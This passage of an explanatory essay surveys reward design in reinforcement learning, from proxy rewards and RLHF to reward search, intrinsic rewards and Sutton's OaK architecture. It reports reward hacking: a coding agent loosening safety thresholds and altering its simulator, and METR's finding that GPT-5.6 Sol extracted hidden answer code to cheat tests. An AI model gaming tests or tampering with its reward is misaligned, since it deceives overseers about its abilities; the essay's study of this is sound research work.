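Engineers often reward an agent for steps towards a goal, because it learns faster when it doesn't have to wait for the final result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent steering a bicycle earned reward for moving closer to its destination. The agent learned to circle the destination without arriving.

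They then construct an example in which very small rewards for a means have the worst possible result. In household terms, a robot waits for the kitchen floor to need washing, which has a 1% chance of happening at each step. It then fills a bucket, for a reward of −1, and on the next step washes the floor, for a reward of 100, before going back to waiting. It can also stay at the tap indefinitely, with a reward of −1 at every step. On average, a robot that does its job spends 100 steps waiting, one at the tap and one washing, for a total reward of 99 over those 102 steps.

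Now suppose the engineer gives 5 points for filling the bucket, instead of charging 1:

| Policy | True reward per step | Reward per step as written |
|---|---|---|
| Wash the floor when it needs it | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay at the tap | −1 | 5 |

The robot stays at the tap for ever, even though the engineer made a full bucket worth only a twentieth as much as a clean floor. Any value above about 0.99 points for a full bucket would have kept it there.

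Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result about rewards that mix the true reward r with the value function V:

proxy = (1 − β)r + βV

Here β is the degree of mixing, and rescaling the proxy or adding a constant to it makes no difference. However small β is, maximising the proxy leaves the agent at the tap if the final reward is large enough and the chances to earn it are rare enough. The example depends on an environment where the agent cannot often return to the high-reward state but can stay in another state that has a high value and a reward well below average. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures in more complex environments with these features, but their theorem covers only the three-state example.

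The engineer mistakenly put a number in the reward function that belonged in the value function. The cue light in the earlier example lost its learned value when the food stopped, but a hand-written reward for the light would have lasted. This is a good reason to let an agent learn for itself what the means to a goal are worth. Extra rewards aren't always harmful, though. In 1999, Ng and others found a way to add them without changing the ranking of policies.

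### How much information does a safe reward need?

Most recorded cases of reward hacking are harmless, and engineers can usually correct the reward once they see the behaviour. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that fixed rewards for outcomes tend to lead to catastrophe when the agent is capable enough. In one of its examples, a utility company rewards a coding agent for keeping power cuts rare and passing simulated safety tests. Most of the power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which is a form of reward tampering.

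They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold somewhere between the performance of two robots. The first is an untrained humanoid robot that acts at random, so it falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function and might rearrange the world into something nobody would want.

Marklund and colleagues then calculate how much information about the designer's preferences a reward function must contain to keep a highly capable agent above the threshold. Their lower bound is D/p, where D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, and p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so she needs a long list of safe ones. If one outcome in a thousand is safe,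 picking one out takes about 10 bits. If each safe outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, she needs to list about a million of them, which takes roughly ten million bits. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that each outcome would take terabytes to specify and that the list would need millions or billions of outcomes.

The proof assumes that the designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment, and that the agent then finds the policy that maximises it. It also assumes that the designer's ratings of different outcomes are independent, so that knowing one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. That is hard to accept, because a rule against killing people excludes a vast number of outcomes in a few words. A second version of the theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a rating, but the groups are still independent. The theorem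 is therefore a strong argument against listing safe outcomes one by one or group by group, and a much weaker one against general principles. The size of the bound also depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are, and ten million bits is only about a megabyte.

The paper also proves that a reward containing very little information can still improve on the starting level if the agent only partly maximises it. Developers do something like this when they stop training early or keep a model close to its earlier behaviour, but they give up some of what the system could have achieved.

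### A current case

In June 2026 the research organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model made by OpenAI. It used over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. The aim was to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains as the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts:

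| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. They don't show what the model learned to maximise, because METR was testing the model, not training it. But the score as written clearly didn't always reflect the ability METR wanted to measure, and people had to decide which successes were genuine.

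### Learning the reward from people's judgements

The usual remedy is to learn the reward from people's judgements instead of writing it. Silver and colleagues recommend human feedback for goals of the "I'll know it when I see it" kind. In the common method, people compare two short stretches of behaviour, A and B, and choose the better one. A program then looks for a reward function that makes their choices likely, on the assumption that

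P(A chosen) = σ(total reward of A − total reward of B)

The function σ turns a difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. The agent then trains on the reward function that the program found, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the judges can recognise a clean kitchen, nobody has to define one.

However, the judges may also mix up means and ends. Marklund and colleagues (2025) describe someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to stay healthy. The formula counts only the rewards within each stretch, so the program treats benefits she expects later as if she had already received them. If people compare single steps and consider where each one leads, then with enough data the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. The robot in the bucket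 example would again stay at the tap. With longer stretches, the program learns a mixture of reward and value, which can have the same effect.

Something similar happened when Ibarz and others trained an agent on a learned reward in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Skalse and colleagues suggest treating learned rewards as aids to training rather than as full specifications to maximise.

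People still have to choose the judges, decide which behaviour to show them and notice when their choices have taught the agent the wrong thing. Developers can pass some of the judging to a model, but then they have to decide what it should approve of. Marklund and colleagues (2026) recommend that people keep correcting the reward while the agent works, and that the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Their theorem does not cover such an agent, so its pessimistic conclusion may not apply. The agent would need a less complete reward at the start, but people would have to keep supplying judgements as long as it was learning.

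## Can search or evolution find the reward instead?

People who correct a robot's reward while it works have to judge its behaviour piece by piece. They could instead let a program try many reward functions, as in the office-cleaning example, and judge only the result, such as the state of the house after a month. They would then not have to decide in advance how much reward to give for a full bucket.

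### The optimal reward framework

In 2010 Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea an exact form. They define the best reward function, r*, as

r* = argmax over r in R of 𝔼[F(h)], where e ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), e⟩

A is an agent with a learning algorithm but no reward function, and R is the set of reward functions it could use. P is a distribution of environments, and e is one environment drawn from it. A(r), the agent with reward function r, acts in e for its lifetime and produces a history h. The fitness function F gives the whole history one score. 𝔼 averages this score over environments and over the chance events within each lifetime, and argmax picks the r with the highest average.

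There are two searches, one inside the other. During its life, the agent searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward under r. Outside the agent, a program searches for the r whose agents score well on F. The program uses F, the outer criterion, to select reward functions, and the agent doesn't have to receive it.

One candidate in R translates fitness directly into reward. If F counts offspring, this fitness-based reward is 1 for each birth and 0 for everything else. Because the search includes it, the winning reward by definition can't do worse on average, but this doesn't show whether any other reward does better.

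### Boxes and worms

In the first experiment, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares that barriers divide into four rooms. Two of the four corners each hold a box, and the boxes' positions change only between lifetimes. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half-open for one step, and the agent must eat during that step before the food escapes. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. F is the number of meals in a lifetime.

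The candidate rewards depended on whether the agent had just eaten and on the state of each box. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 of them. In the harder version of the experiment, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and there was no food for the first 10,000. These were the winning rewards in that version:

| State | Best reward | Best fitness-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
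| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, a box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Under the fitness-based reward, all hungry states are equally bad, so opening an empty box makes no difference, but under the best reward it makes the next step slightly less bad. An agent that learns from the best reward spends the first half of its life playing with empty boxes, so it already knows the way to them when food arrives. It then runs back and forth between the two boxes, while an agent with the fitness-based reward mostly waits beside one box for it to close. The best reward also did better when there was food from the start. Singh and colleagues plot the size of the advantage in both cases but don't give the numbers.

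They see a division of labour in this result. The search finds what holds in every lifetime, such as the need to open a box before eating, and each agent learns what holds only in its own, such as how to reach the boxes. The experiment illustrates this division more than it tests it, because no candidate reward could refer to the agent's location.

Opening a box is a means to eating, and rewarding a means kept the robot in the earlier example at its tap for ever. Similarly, the agents of a few candidates here kept both boxes open even more often than the winner's agent did, but didn't take the time to eat. The search rejected these candidates because F counts only meals. A search can measure how large a reward for a means can safely be, which a person would have to guess, at least in the environments it samples.

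Singh and colleagues tuned those environments, however. They chose the 10% chance of closing by experiment, so that walking to the other box usually takes less time than waiting for the first one to close. The result shows that a search can find a reward for play in environments where play is useful, but it doesn't show how often play is useful.

The second experiment puts a bird in a three-by-three grid of dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can detect a worm only on its own square. It learns a model of its world and plans with it, but the model takes account only of what the bird currently observes, so it can't represent which corridors the bird has just checked. The candidate rewards had the form

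r = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state, so the second term pays for actions that the bird has neglected. The search had only to find the two weights, β₁ and β₂:

| Reward | Weight on eating (β₁) | Weight on neglected actions (β₂) | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
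| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird with the fitness-based reward usually got stuck because its model kept predicting food in places where it had eaten before. Under the best reward, the one whose birds caught the most worms, eating a worm gives a reward of 0.147. Taking an action that the bird last took ten steps ago gives 0.989 × 0.9, or about 0.89, which is six times as much.

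### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

The winning rewards made up for limits in both agents. Singh and colleagues grant that a simple fitness-based reward would have been enough in the boxes world if the agent had had plenty of time in a stable environment and a learning method that eventually reaches the best policy. Their agent died too soon for that. The bird lived long enough but planned with a model that had no memory, and the count c supplied some of that memory through the reward.

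Singh and colleagues cite Samuelson and Swinkels, who argued much the same about people. Someone who fully understood how the world works would do best by caring only about the number of her descendants. Without that understanding, she does better if she also values eating and sex.

The safe kind of extra reward that Ng and others described in 1999 wouldn't have solved the problem. It never changes which policy is best, and its effect wears off as the agent learns. In the boxes world, the effect might have worn off before the food arrived. The bird needed a lasting change, since the policy that looked best under its faulty model got it stuck.

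This makes the second experiment's margin less impressive than it looks. The bird caught 409 worms with the winning reward and only 1 with the fitness-based reward, but a bird that moved at random caught 60, so the fitness-based reward was a very weak baseline for this learner. Engineers could instead have given the bird's model a memory and left the fitness-based reward in place. If they added the memory later and kept the winning reward, the bird would probably still seek out neglected actions, because these would earn it far more reward than worms. A reward function that compensates for one learner's weaknesses may therefore be wrong for a better learner.

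The framework also gives a reason for the continuum between intrinsic and extrinsic reward that Barto described. No primary reward is evolutionary success itself, since even sex only predicts that an animal's genes will last. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, treat the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic reward as one of degree. Singh and colleagues can also explain why so many intrinsic rewards depend on what happens inside the agent. The agent's surroundings change between environments, but its body and memory go with it, so a search across environments can rely on them.

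### Evolution as the search

Singh and colleagues compared candidates more or less exhaustively, but evolution can also do the searching. In an early example, *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether learning could work with natural selection as the only feedback. Their simulated organisms inherited a network that evaluated their situation, and they learned from its evaluations during their lives. Nobody scored the organisms, but those whose inherited evaluations led them into bad habits tended to leave fewer descendants.

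Learning and evolution together were more successful than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. Ackley and Littman then ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit, until it died out. Their account of its history includes the Baldwin effect, in which learning keeps organisms alive while evolution gradually builds in what they would otherwise have to learn. It also includes shielding, in which one kind of adaptation compensates for flaws in another, so selection doesn't remove them. An inherited evaluation can therefore be poor for a long time without doing visible harm.

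Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) found a similar drawback in another population of agents. Learning kept agents alive where evolution alone led to extinction, but it also hid how badly adapted some of them were. They also found a second effect that worked against evolution, and removed it by giving the agents a reward for mating, which they added by hand rather than evolved.

Evolving an evaluation doesn't remove the need to start with one. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, simulated populations whose "motivation systems", the mechanisms by which animals judge their own actions, evolved together with their behaviour. In line with the regress argument, they hold that an animal can improve its behaviour by learning only if it is born with some way of evaluating how its actions affect reproduction.

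### Learning the reward by gradient

Testing 54,000 candidates to fill in seven numbers is already laborious, and nobody could search the weights of a neural network this way. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, found a method that improves the reward function while the agent is still learning. Their agent has a policy network with weights θ (theta) and a reward network with weights η (eta), which computes an intrinsic reward for each action in each situation. The environment also provides an extrinsic reward, such as points in a video game. The method repeats four steps:

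1. The agent plays with its current policy and records what happens.
2. It changes θ to θ′ in order to earn more of both rewards, the points plus λ times the intrinsic reward. The number λ (lambda) sets how much the intrinsic reward counts.
3. It estimates how the expected points, J, would change if θ′ were slightly different, and how θ′ would have changed if η had been slightly different.
4. It multiplies the two estimates to get the effect of η on the points, and adjusts η to earn more points.

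The multiplication in the last step is the chain rule from calculus:

∇η J = ∇θ′ J × ∇η θ′

∇ (nabla) stands for the rate at which one quantity changes with another. Suppose η and θ are single numbers: η is a bonus for turning left, and θ sets how often the agent turns left. If raising the bonus by 1 would have raised θ′ by 0.1, and each unit of θ′ adds 3 points, then each unit of bonus adds 0.3 points. With a step size of 0.5, the bonus rises by 0.15. If each unit of θ′ subtracted 3 points, the bonus would fall by 0.15. Both rewards shape the policy, but only the points determine how the intrinsic reward changes.

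Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps on each. The agent with a learned reward beat an otherwise identical agent on all 15, and by more than 10% on nine. The comparison somewhat favours the learned-reward agent, because they tried a range of settings for it on each game and plotted the best, but left the ordinary agent on its defaults. The learned-reward agent also beat an agent that received a small constant bonus for every step it stayed alive on 13 of the games.

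Their tests on simulated bodies that learn to move are more convincing, because they used the same settings for all five bodies. To make the task harder, they held back the extrinsic reward and delivered it only every 20 steps. Adding the learned intrinsic reward helped with four bodies and did harm with the fifth, Ant. They then trained the policy on the intrinsic reward alone, while the reward network continued to learn from the extrinsic one. Compared with using both rewards, the results were about as good for three bodies, better for one and worse for one. So an agent's policy can learn a task by training only on a reward function that no person wrote, although the extrinsic reward still shaped that function.

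In the Atari games, the intrinsic reward for most actions varied as the game went on, so the reward networks hadn't just learned to favour certain buttons. With the simulated bodies, a bonus for staying alive could not have replaced the learned reward, because such a bonus gives the agent no reason to move forward. These results show that the learned reward depends on the situation, but not which features of the situation matter.

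The method also seems limited to short-term effects, because it evaluates a change in the reward by its effect on the next policy update. In the harder version of the boxes world, the extrinsic reward would be zero for the first 10,000 steps, so nothing would lead the method to reward the agent for opening a box. A search that scores whole lifetimes can find that reward because its scores include the second half of each lifetime.

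A language model could also write candidate reward functions as program code, which people would find easier to inspect than tables of numbers or networks. It could revise the code after each round of training, but the revisions would still require a score for how well the trained agents had behaved.

### Rewards that parents pass on

In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, a simulation study from Oxford, Bailey (2025) tries to do without such a score. Bailey argues that a permanent objective set by the modeller would end up directing the agents' behaviour and might not suit new conditions, so he lets survival define success instead.

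Bailey's world contains plants and creatures called Ents, which eat, mate, pick things up and at first live for up to 200 seconds. An Ent's reward is a weighted sum of what happens to it. He found the starting weights by trial and error. They included 0.3 for food, 1 for producing offspring, 0.3 for picking up a coin and −1 for dying early. The coins are useless, and collecting them takes time and energy.

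The weights then change from one generation to the next. Each Ent inherits weights from its mother, along with a forecast of how much of each reward an Ent will have collected by a given age. When an Ent becomes a mother, the program compares what she has collected with the forecast. If she has collected more from coins than forecast, her offspring inherit a slightly higher weight for coins and a higher forecast, and if she has collected less, both go down. The weight for pain, which covers early death, never changes, and the other weights are relative to it.

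By itself, this rule favours whatever mothers do often, so a mother that collects coins obsessively raises the coin reward for her offspring. Differences in who becomes a mother correct this, because Ents that spend their time on coins tend to have fewer offspring and so pass on fewer adjustments.

Bailey tested this by steadily increasing the supply of coins. It started at 10 coins every ten seconds and reached either 107 or 150 after 10,000 seconds. Populations with fixed behaviour always died out at constant rates of 50 or more. He ran the test with and without learning, reward updating and the evolution of bodily traits such as size:

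| Condition | Populations that survived the slower increase | Populations that survived the faster increase |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward, with or without learning and evolution | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Learning and reward updating | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Learning, reward updating and evolution | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Populations that kept learning under a fixed reward lasted about 50% longer than those that didn't learn, but they still collected coins until they died out. With reward updating, the average weight for coins fell from 0.3 to between 0.03 and 0.04. The Ents still picked up nearby coins, but no longer passed up food or mates for them. When the coins increased quickly, adding evolution caused the population to die out. Bailey suggests that random changes in bodily traits did more harm than good, and that the population collapsed before the rewards could adjust.

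In further tests, Bailey changed what the coins did. When they acted as vitamins, giving Ents energy and making them more likely to reproduce, all 12 populations survived and the coin weight rose to its maximum of 1. When the coins were a weak poison and increased slowly, 9 of 12 populations survived and the weight fell to about 0.01. None of the 12 populations survived a stronger poison that increased faster.

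The coin experiment shows a population correcting a bad reward, which is easier than creating a good one. Bailey describes the starting weight for coins as artificially high. A later test comes closer to creating a reward. He raised a population without coins, set the coin weight to 0.001 and then introduced either ordinary coins or vitamins. The weight stayed near zero for coins and climbed to 1 for vitamins. But the reward function already had a term for coins, and the updating rule could only change that term's weight. Bailey discusses agents that would recognise new things worth rewarding and add them to the function, but he didn't build any.

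It is also hard to say that any single Ent built its own reward. An Ent keeps the weights it was born with and adjusts only those of its offspring. All the Ents share one policy, so a mother's adjustments affect her offspring's behaviour only by slightly changing what the whole population learns. Bailey compares the process to a majority vote.

The weights did not rise systematically under stable conditions, which Bailey takes as a sign that the Ents weren't inflating their own rewards. He is less sure about the populations that survived the slower increase with evolution switched on. Their bodies became smaller and their maximum lifespan fell from 200 to about 118 seconds. The population grew so large that it could collect nearly all the coins and still survive.

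### Who chose the outer criterion?

In each of these cases, something sorted the rewards that lasted from those that didn't:

| Case | Outer criterion | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes and worms | Meals in a lifetime, averaged over a set of environments | Singh and colleagues |
| Evolved evaluation networks | Survival and reproduction in a simulated world | Ackley and Littman, who built the world |
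| Gradient-learned rewards | Game points, or the standard reward for each simulated body | The designers of the games and benchmarks, whose scores Zheng and colleagues adopted |
| Ents | Survival and reproduction under the simulation's rules | Bailey, who wrote the rules |

Bailey would probably disagree with the last row. He argues that the true goal of such a population stays hidden even from someone who knows its rewards. If the weight for food rose to 1 and the others fell, the population's goal might appear to be eating, when the real advantage lay in starving out a rival species that competed for space. That is a good reason not to infer a goal from the weights, but we can still identify what determined which Ents survived and bred, because Bailey set those requirements. When he made picking up a coin a source of energy instead of a waste of time, the weight the population settled on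 rose from almost nothing to the maximum.

For someone who wants a clean kitchen, a search moves the problem from the reward function to F. This can help, because judging a house after a month is easier than scoring every step of the housework. But if F counts only the hours in which the kitchen is clean, a thorough search will favour reward functions that lead robots to get rid of the family. The search also has to run bad candidates for a full lifetime before it can reject them, which is harmless with simulated birds but not with robots in a family's kitchen.

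## Can an agent build its own hierarchy of goals beneath a given reward?

Searching for a good reward function requires running many agents through whole lifetimes. A single agent could instead keep the reward its engineers supplied and set itself subtasks, such as the can-collecting robot's practice trips to the kitchen door. Once the robot can make the trip reliably, it can use that skill as a single step in later subtasks, and so begin to build a hierarchy.

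### Skills that work like actions

Researchers call such a skill an option. Singh and colleagues, in a paper from 2004, compare it to a subroutine in a computer program and give it three parts:

- an initiation set, which contains the states where the agent can start the option
- a policy, which chooses actions while the option runs
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state

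The option "go to the kitchen door" can start in any room. Its policy steers the robot towards the door, and the option ends when the robot arrives. The policy chooses movements as the robot goes, so it can steer round a chair that someone has left in the corridor. An option can also call other options. For example, "fetch the kitchen cans" might begin with "go to the kitchen door".

Options help most with planning. The agent can learn a model of an option, which predicts where the option will end and how much reward the agent will collect on the way. A robot that plans one movement at a time may have to look fifty steps ahead to compare the kitchen with the meeting room. With a model of each trip, it can compare them in two steps.

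In most early work, designers supplied the options. They fixed where each option could start, when it should stop and what counted as doing it well, and the agent only improved the policy. An agent that builds its own hierarchy must also make these choices itself.

### The playroom

In a 2004 experiment, Singh and colleagues had an agent create its own options in a simulated playroom. The room contains a light switch, a ball, a bell, a toy monkey and two blocks, one that turns music on and one that turns it off. The agent has an eye, a hand and a marker that it can move, and it can use an object only when its eye and hand are both on it. A kicked ball rolls to the marker, so the agent can ring the bell by putting the marker there first. The monkey cries out only if the bell rings while the room is dark and the music is on. Making it cry out takes 14 actions, partly because the agent needs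 the light on to tell the blocks apart and then has to turn it off again.

The agent starts by acting at random, and only changes in light and sound count as salient events. The first time it happens to turn the light on, it creates an option for doing so and begins to learn a model of that option. The option's initiation set, the states in which it can be started, begins with the state the agent was in just before the light came on and grows to include states that lead to that one.

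As in the earlier lamp example, the agent receives an intrinsic reward proportional to the model's prediction error each time the event recurs. The agent returns to the switch for this reward, and practice improves both the skill and the model until the event is no longer surprising. Singh and colleagues describe the agent as getting "bored" and moving on.

The agent learned to work the light early and to make the monkey cry out last. It kept using the light switch long after the light had stopped being rewarding in itself, because it needed light to find the music block. It learned the harder skills fairly quickly once it had the easier ones. Singh and colleagues inspected the policies for the harder skills and confirmed that these policies used the easier skills as steps.

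They then tested whether the skills helped with an assigned task. Two agents started with no knowledge and received an ordinary reward only when the monkey cried out. The agent that also received the intrinsic reward learned the task much more easily, on average over 100 repetitions.

However, the test somewhat favoured the agent, because the monkey's cry is a change in sound and the intrinsic reward already encouraged the agent to practise what the task required. Singh and colleagues expect such skills to help with a wide variety of tasks, but they tried only this one. The agent built a hierarchy that nobody had specified, but it did so from a list of interesting events that its designers had chosen with some idea of what the room contained.

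### Subtasks that respect the reward

Surprise is also a doubtful guide to which skills are worth having. An office robot might find the fire alarm fascinating. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tie each subtask to the ordinary reward instead. The agent aims at a feature, meaning a number it computes from its state, such as 1 at the kitchen doorway and 0 everywhere else. But it still counts the reward it collects or loses on the way. It looks for a policy and a stopping rule that maximise

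𝔼[R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₖ + γᵏ⁻¹z(Sₖ)]

Here k is the step on which the option stops, Sₖ is the state it stops in, and z is the stopping value:

z(s) = V(s) + (w̄ − w) x(s)

V(s) is the agent's ordinary forecast for state s, and x(s) is the size of the feature there. The weight w is how much each unit of the feature currently adds to the forecast. The bonus weight w̄ is one of the highest values w has had.

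Suppose the doorway is usually worth 0.2, but is worth 1 on the day after a party, when the kitchen is full of cans. The robot then trains its "reach the doorway" option with a stopping value of 0.2 + (1 − 0.2) × 1 = 1. This lets it prepare on ordinary days for the days when the doorway is worth more. The robot would not need to prepare if the doorway's worth never changed, because it could learn that worth once. If the stopping value were just V(s), the subtask would be the same as the main task.

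Now suppose there is wet varnish between the robot and the doorway, and each step on it costs 1 point. The direct route takes 8 steps, and the third, fourth and fifth are on the varnish. A detour takes 12 steps and costs nothing. A shortest-path subtask, which is a common alternative, charges 1 point for every step and ignores the varnish. With a discount of 0.99, the two subtasks score the routes like this:

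| Subtask | Direct route | Detour | Route learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | −7.7 | −11.4 | Direct |
| Reward-respecting | −1.98 | 0.90 | Detour |

In the second row, the direct route earns 0.93 for reaching the doorway but loses 2.91 on the varnish.

Sutton and colleagues' own example has the same structure. Two rooms on a grid are joined by a single hallway square. The agent starts in one room and earns 1 point for reaching a goal in the other, but loses 1 point for each step it takes in a region between the start and the hallway. The shortest-path option went straight through the penalised region, while the reward-respecting option went round it.

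They then gave a planner the models of the four basic movements, with or without a model of one of these options. The planner eventually found the best policy in every case. Compared with using the movements alone, it got there much faster with the reward-respecting option and more slowly with the shortest-path option. Sutton and colleagues suggest that the shortest-path option slowed planning because each extra option gives the planner one more possibility to check in every state, and this one was rarely part of a good route. A poor subgoal can therefore be worse than none, though here it only slowed the planner and did not change which policy was best.

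The playroom agent had also counted ordinary reward while training its skills, but it received that reward only for the monkey's cry, so there were no penalties to avoid.

### How other kinds of option compare

A second experiment used four rooms joined by four hallways, with a costly region as before. Each movement went in the intended direction only two times in three. Sutton and colleagues compared four ways of producing options by how quickly a planner could use them:

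| Kind of option | What it is trained to do | Speed of planning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-respecting | Reach a hallway while counting the ordinary reward on the way | Fastest |
| Shortest-path | Reach a hallway in as few steps as possible | Second |
| Eigenoption | Move along a direction derived from how the squares of the grid connect | Third |
| Option-critic | Increase the ordinary reward, with no separate subtask | Slowest |

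Planning with only the basic movements was at first slower than planning with eigenoptions, but it later overtook them and finished slightly ahead of every kind of option. Sutton and colleagues doubt that this final lead matters, because the results are the planner's own estimates, some of which were higher than any policy could achieve.

The option-critic result is the most informative, because that method optimises only the ordinary reward and still came last. Its options worked well in the states the agent often visited but looked random in much of the grid. The planner updated states across the whole grid, so it kept encountering those where the options were poor. Sutton and colleagues also point out that the method gives its options no stopping values of their own, so it rarely produced four distinct and useful skills. Besides respecting the reward, then, each subtask must have a different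 goal from the main task and from the other subtasks.

These are small grids, and the researchers chose the hallways as the target features and set the bonus weight to 1. Sutton and colleagues say their approach reduces the problem of finding skills to deciding which features to maximise. This is progress, because it rules out the mistake of ignoring the costs on the way. But somebody or something still has to pick the features, and Sutton and colleagues describe feature-attaining subtasks as arguably the most novel and "the most unproved" idea in the paper.

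### OaK: letting the agent choose the features

Sutton's OaK architecture, short for Options and Knowledge, hands that choice to the agent. It is the eleventh of twelve research steps in a document by Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022), in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, and Sutton presented it more fully in a talk that Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) summarises. The agent would repeat a loop:

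1. It constructs new features from the ones it has. The office robot might combine "next to a table" with "a meeting has just ended".
2. It ranks its features by how much they help its learning and planning. The new one should rank highly if people leave cans behind after meetings.
3. It poses a reward-respecting subtask for each of the top features, with a bonus for stopping where the feature is high.
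4. It learns an option that solves each subtask.
5. It learns a model of each option.
6. It plans with these models to improve its policy for the ordinary reward.
7. It keeps what proved useful and replaces the rest. If an option's model never helps with planning, the agent eventually deletes the model, the option and the subtask, and tries a feature that it has not used before.

All the steps run continuously and at the same time, so there is no separate training period. What the agent learns in the later steps changes how it ranks features in the earlier ones. A robot that had learned to reach tables after meetings could build further features and skills on that skill, and nobody would have to decide how many layers there should be.

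The Alberta Plan also describes combining subtasks, which it compares to playing a chord on a keyboard. In one version, the robot could aim to end up both next to a table after a meeting and with a well-charged battery. It would receive a bonus for both features when it stopped, and would still count the ordinary reward it received on the way.

OaK keeps the reward hypothesis, which Sutton restated in his talk. In the Alberta Plan, Sutton and colleagues write that the reward is a single number and "defines the ultimate goal of the agent". An OaK agent would create its own subtasks, each with its own standard of success, and in that sense it would build a great many criteria of its own. But each standard includes the ordinary reward, and the agent keeps a subtask only if it helps the agent plan for more of that reward. OaK is therefore an ambitious version of an agent setting its own subtasks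 beneath a given reward, and it doesn't attempt to have the agent acquire or revise the reward function.

Better subgoals therefore help an agent pursue whatever reward it has, including a bad one. An OaK robot rewarded only for a clean kitchen might well construct the feature "nobody is at home", because people make kitchens dirty, and become very good at getting people to leave.

### The missing steps

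No complete OaK agent exists yet. In 2022 the Alberta Plan described learning value functions and policies as the best understood part of its basic agent. Perception, which turns raw observations into the state that all the other parts rely on, was perhaps the least understood. Researchers knew in principle how to learn the models, though doing so was difficult in practice. They also had methods for planning in simple cases, but it was unclear how to plan well with approximate models and skills of varying length.

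In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton still lists two main gaps. One is continual deep learning. A neural network that trains on one new example after another tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. This would be especially damaging for OaK, because an agent that forgot how to reach the kitchen would also lose every skill that uses the trip as a step.

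Sutton calls the problem "totally curable". He proposes giving each weight in the network its own learning speed, so that most of them barely move when a new example arrives. He would also keep adding new units with random weights and let training determine which are useful. He has not yet combined the two ideas successfully, but hopes to in the next couple of years.

The other gap is finding the right abstractions, which covers the first three steps of the loop. Sutton's own grid agents learned their models from 50,000 random steps and then planned with them, so he goes too far when he says in the same interview that no system in the field has done this. Javed, a former student of his, immediately narrows the claim to models built on abstractions that the system discovered for itself. The narrower claim fits the grid experiments, where the researchers supplied the features.

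In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's company, to found Oak Lab, as BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports. They want to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. Javed concedes in the interview that this is impossible with current technology, because storing that many parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts alone.

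The lab's first research post is about continual learning. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, it compares the standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, with Sutton's older algorithm IDBD and a new version for neural networks, NetworkIDBD. The standard method adjusts all the parameters in response to every error, so it partly learns the noise in its data. The other two assign credit selectively to signals that help with prediction. In the lab's own tests, they learned the real pattern, while noise prevented the standard method from doing so.

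If the result holds up on harder problems, it would help with the first gap. It might also help indirectly with the second, since an agent that can tell useful signals from noise has a better basis for ranking features. But the result does not show an agent posing useful subtasks for itself.

### Can a subgoal outlive its purpose?

Suppose the robot has become very good at reaching the kitchen, and then the office moves its drinks machine upstairs. Critics may worry that the robot will keep going to the kitchen because it now treats the trip as a goal in itself. The bonus weight seems to support this worry because it attaches a number to a means, much as the engineer did when she gave the robot 5 points for filling a bucket.

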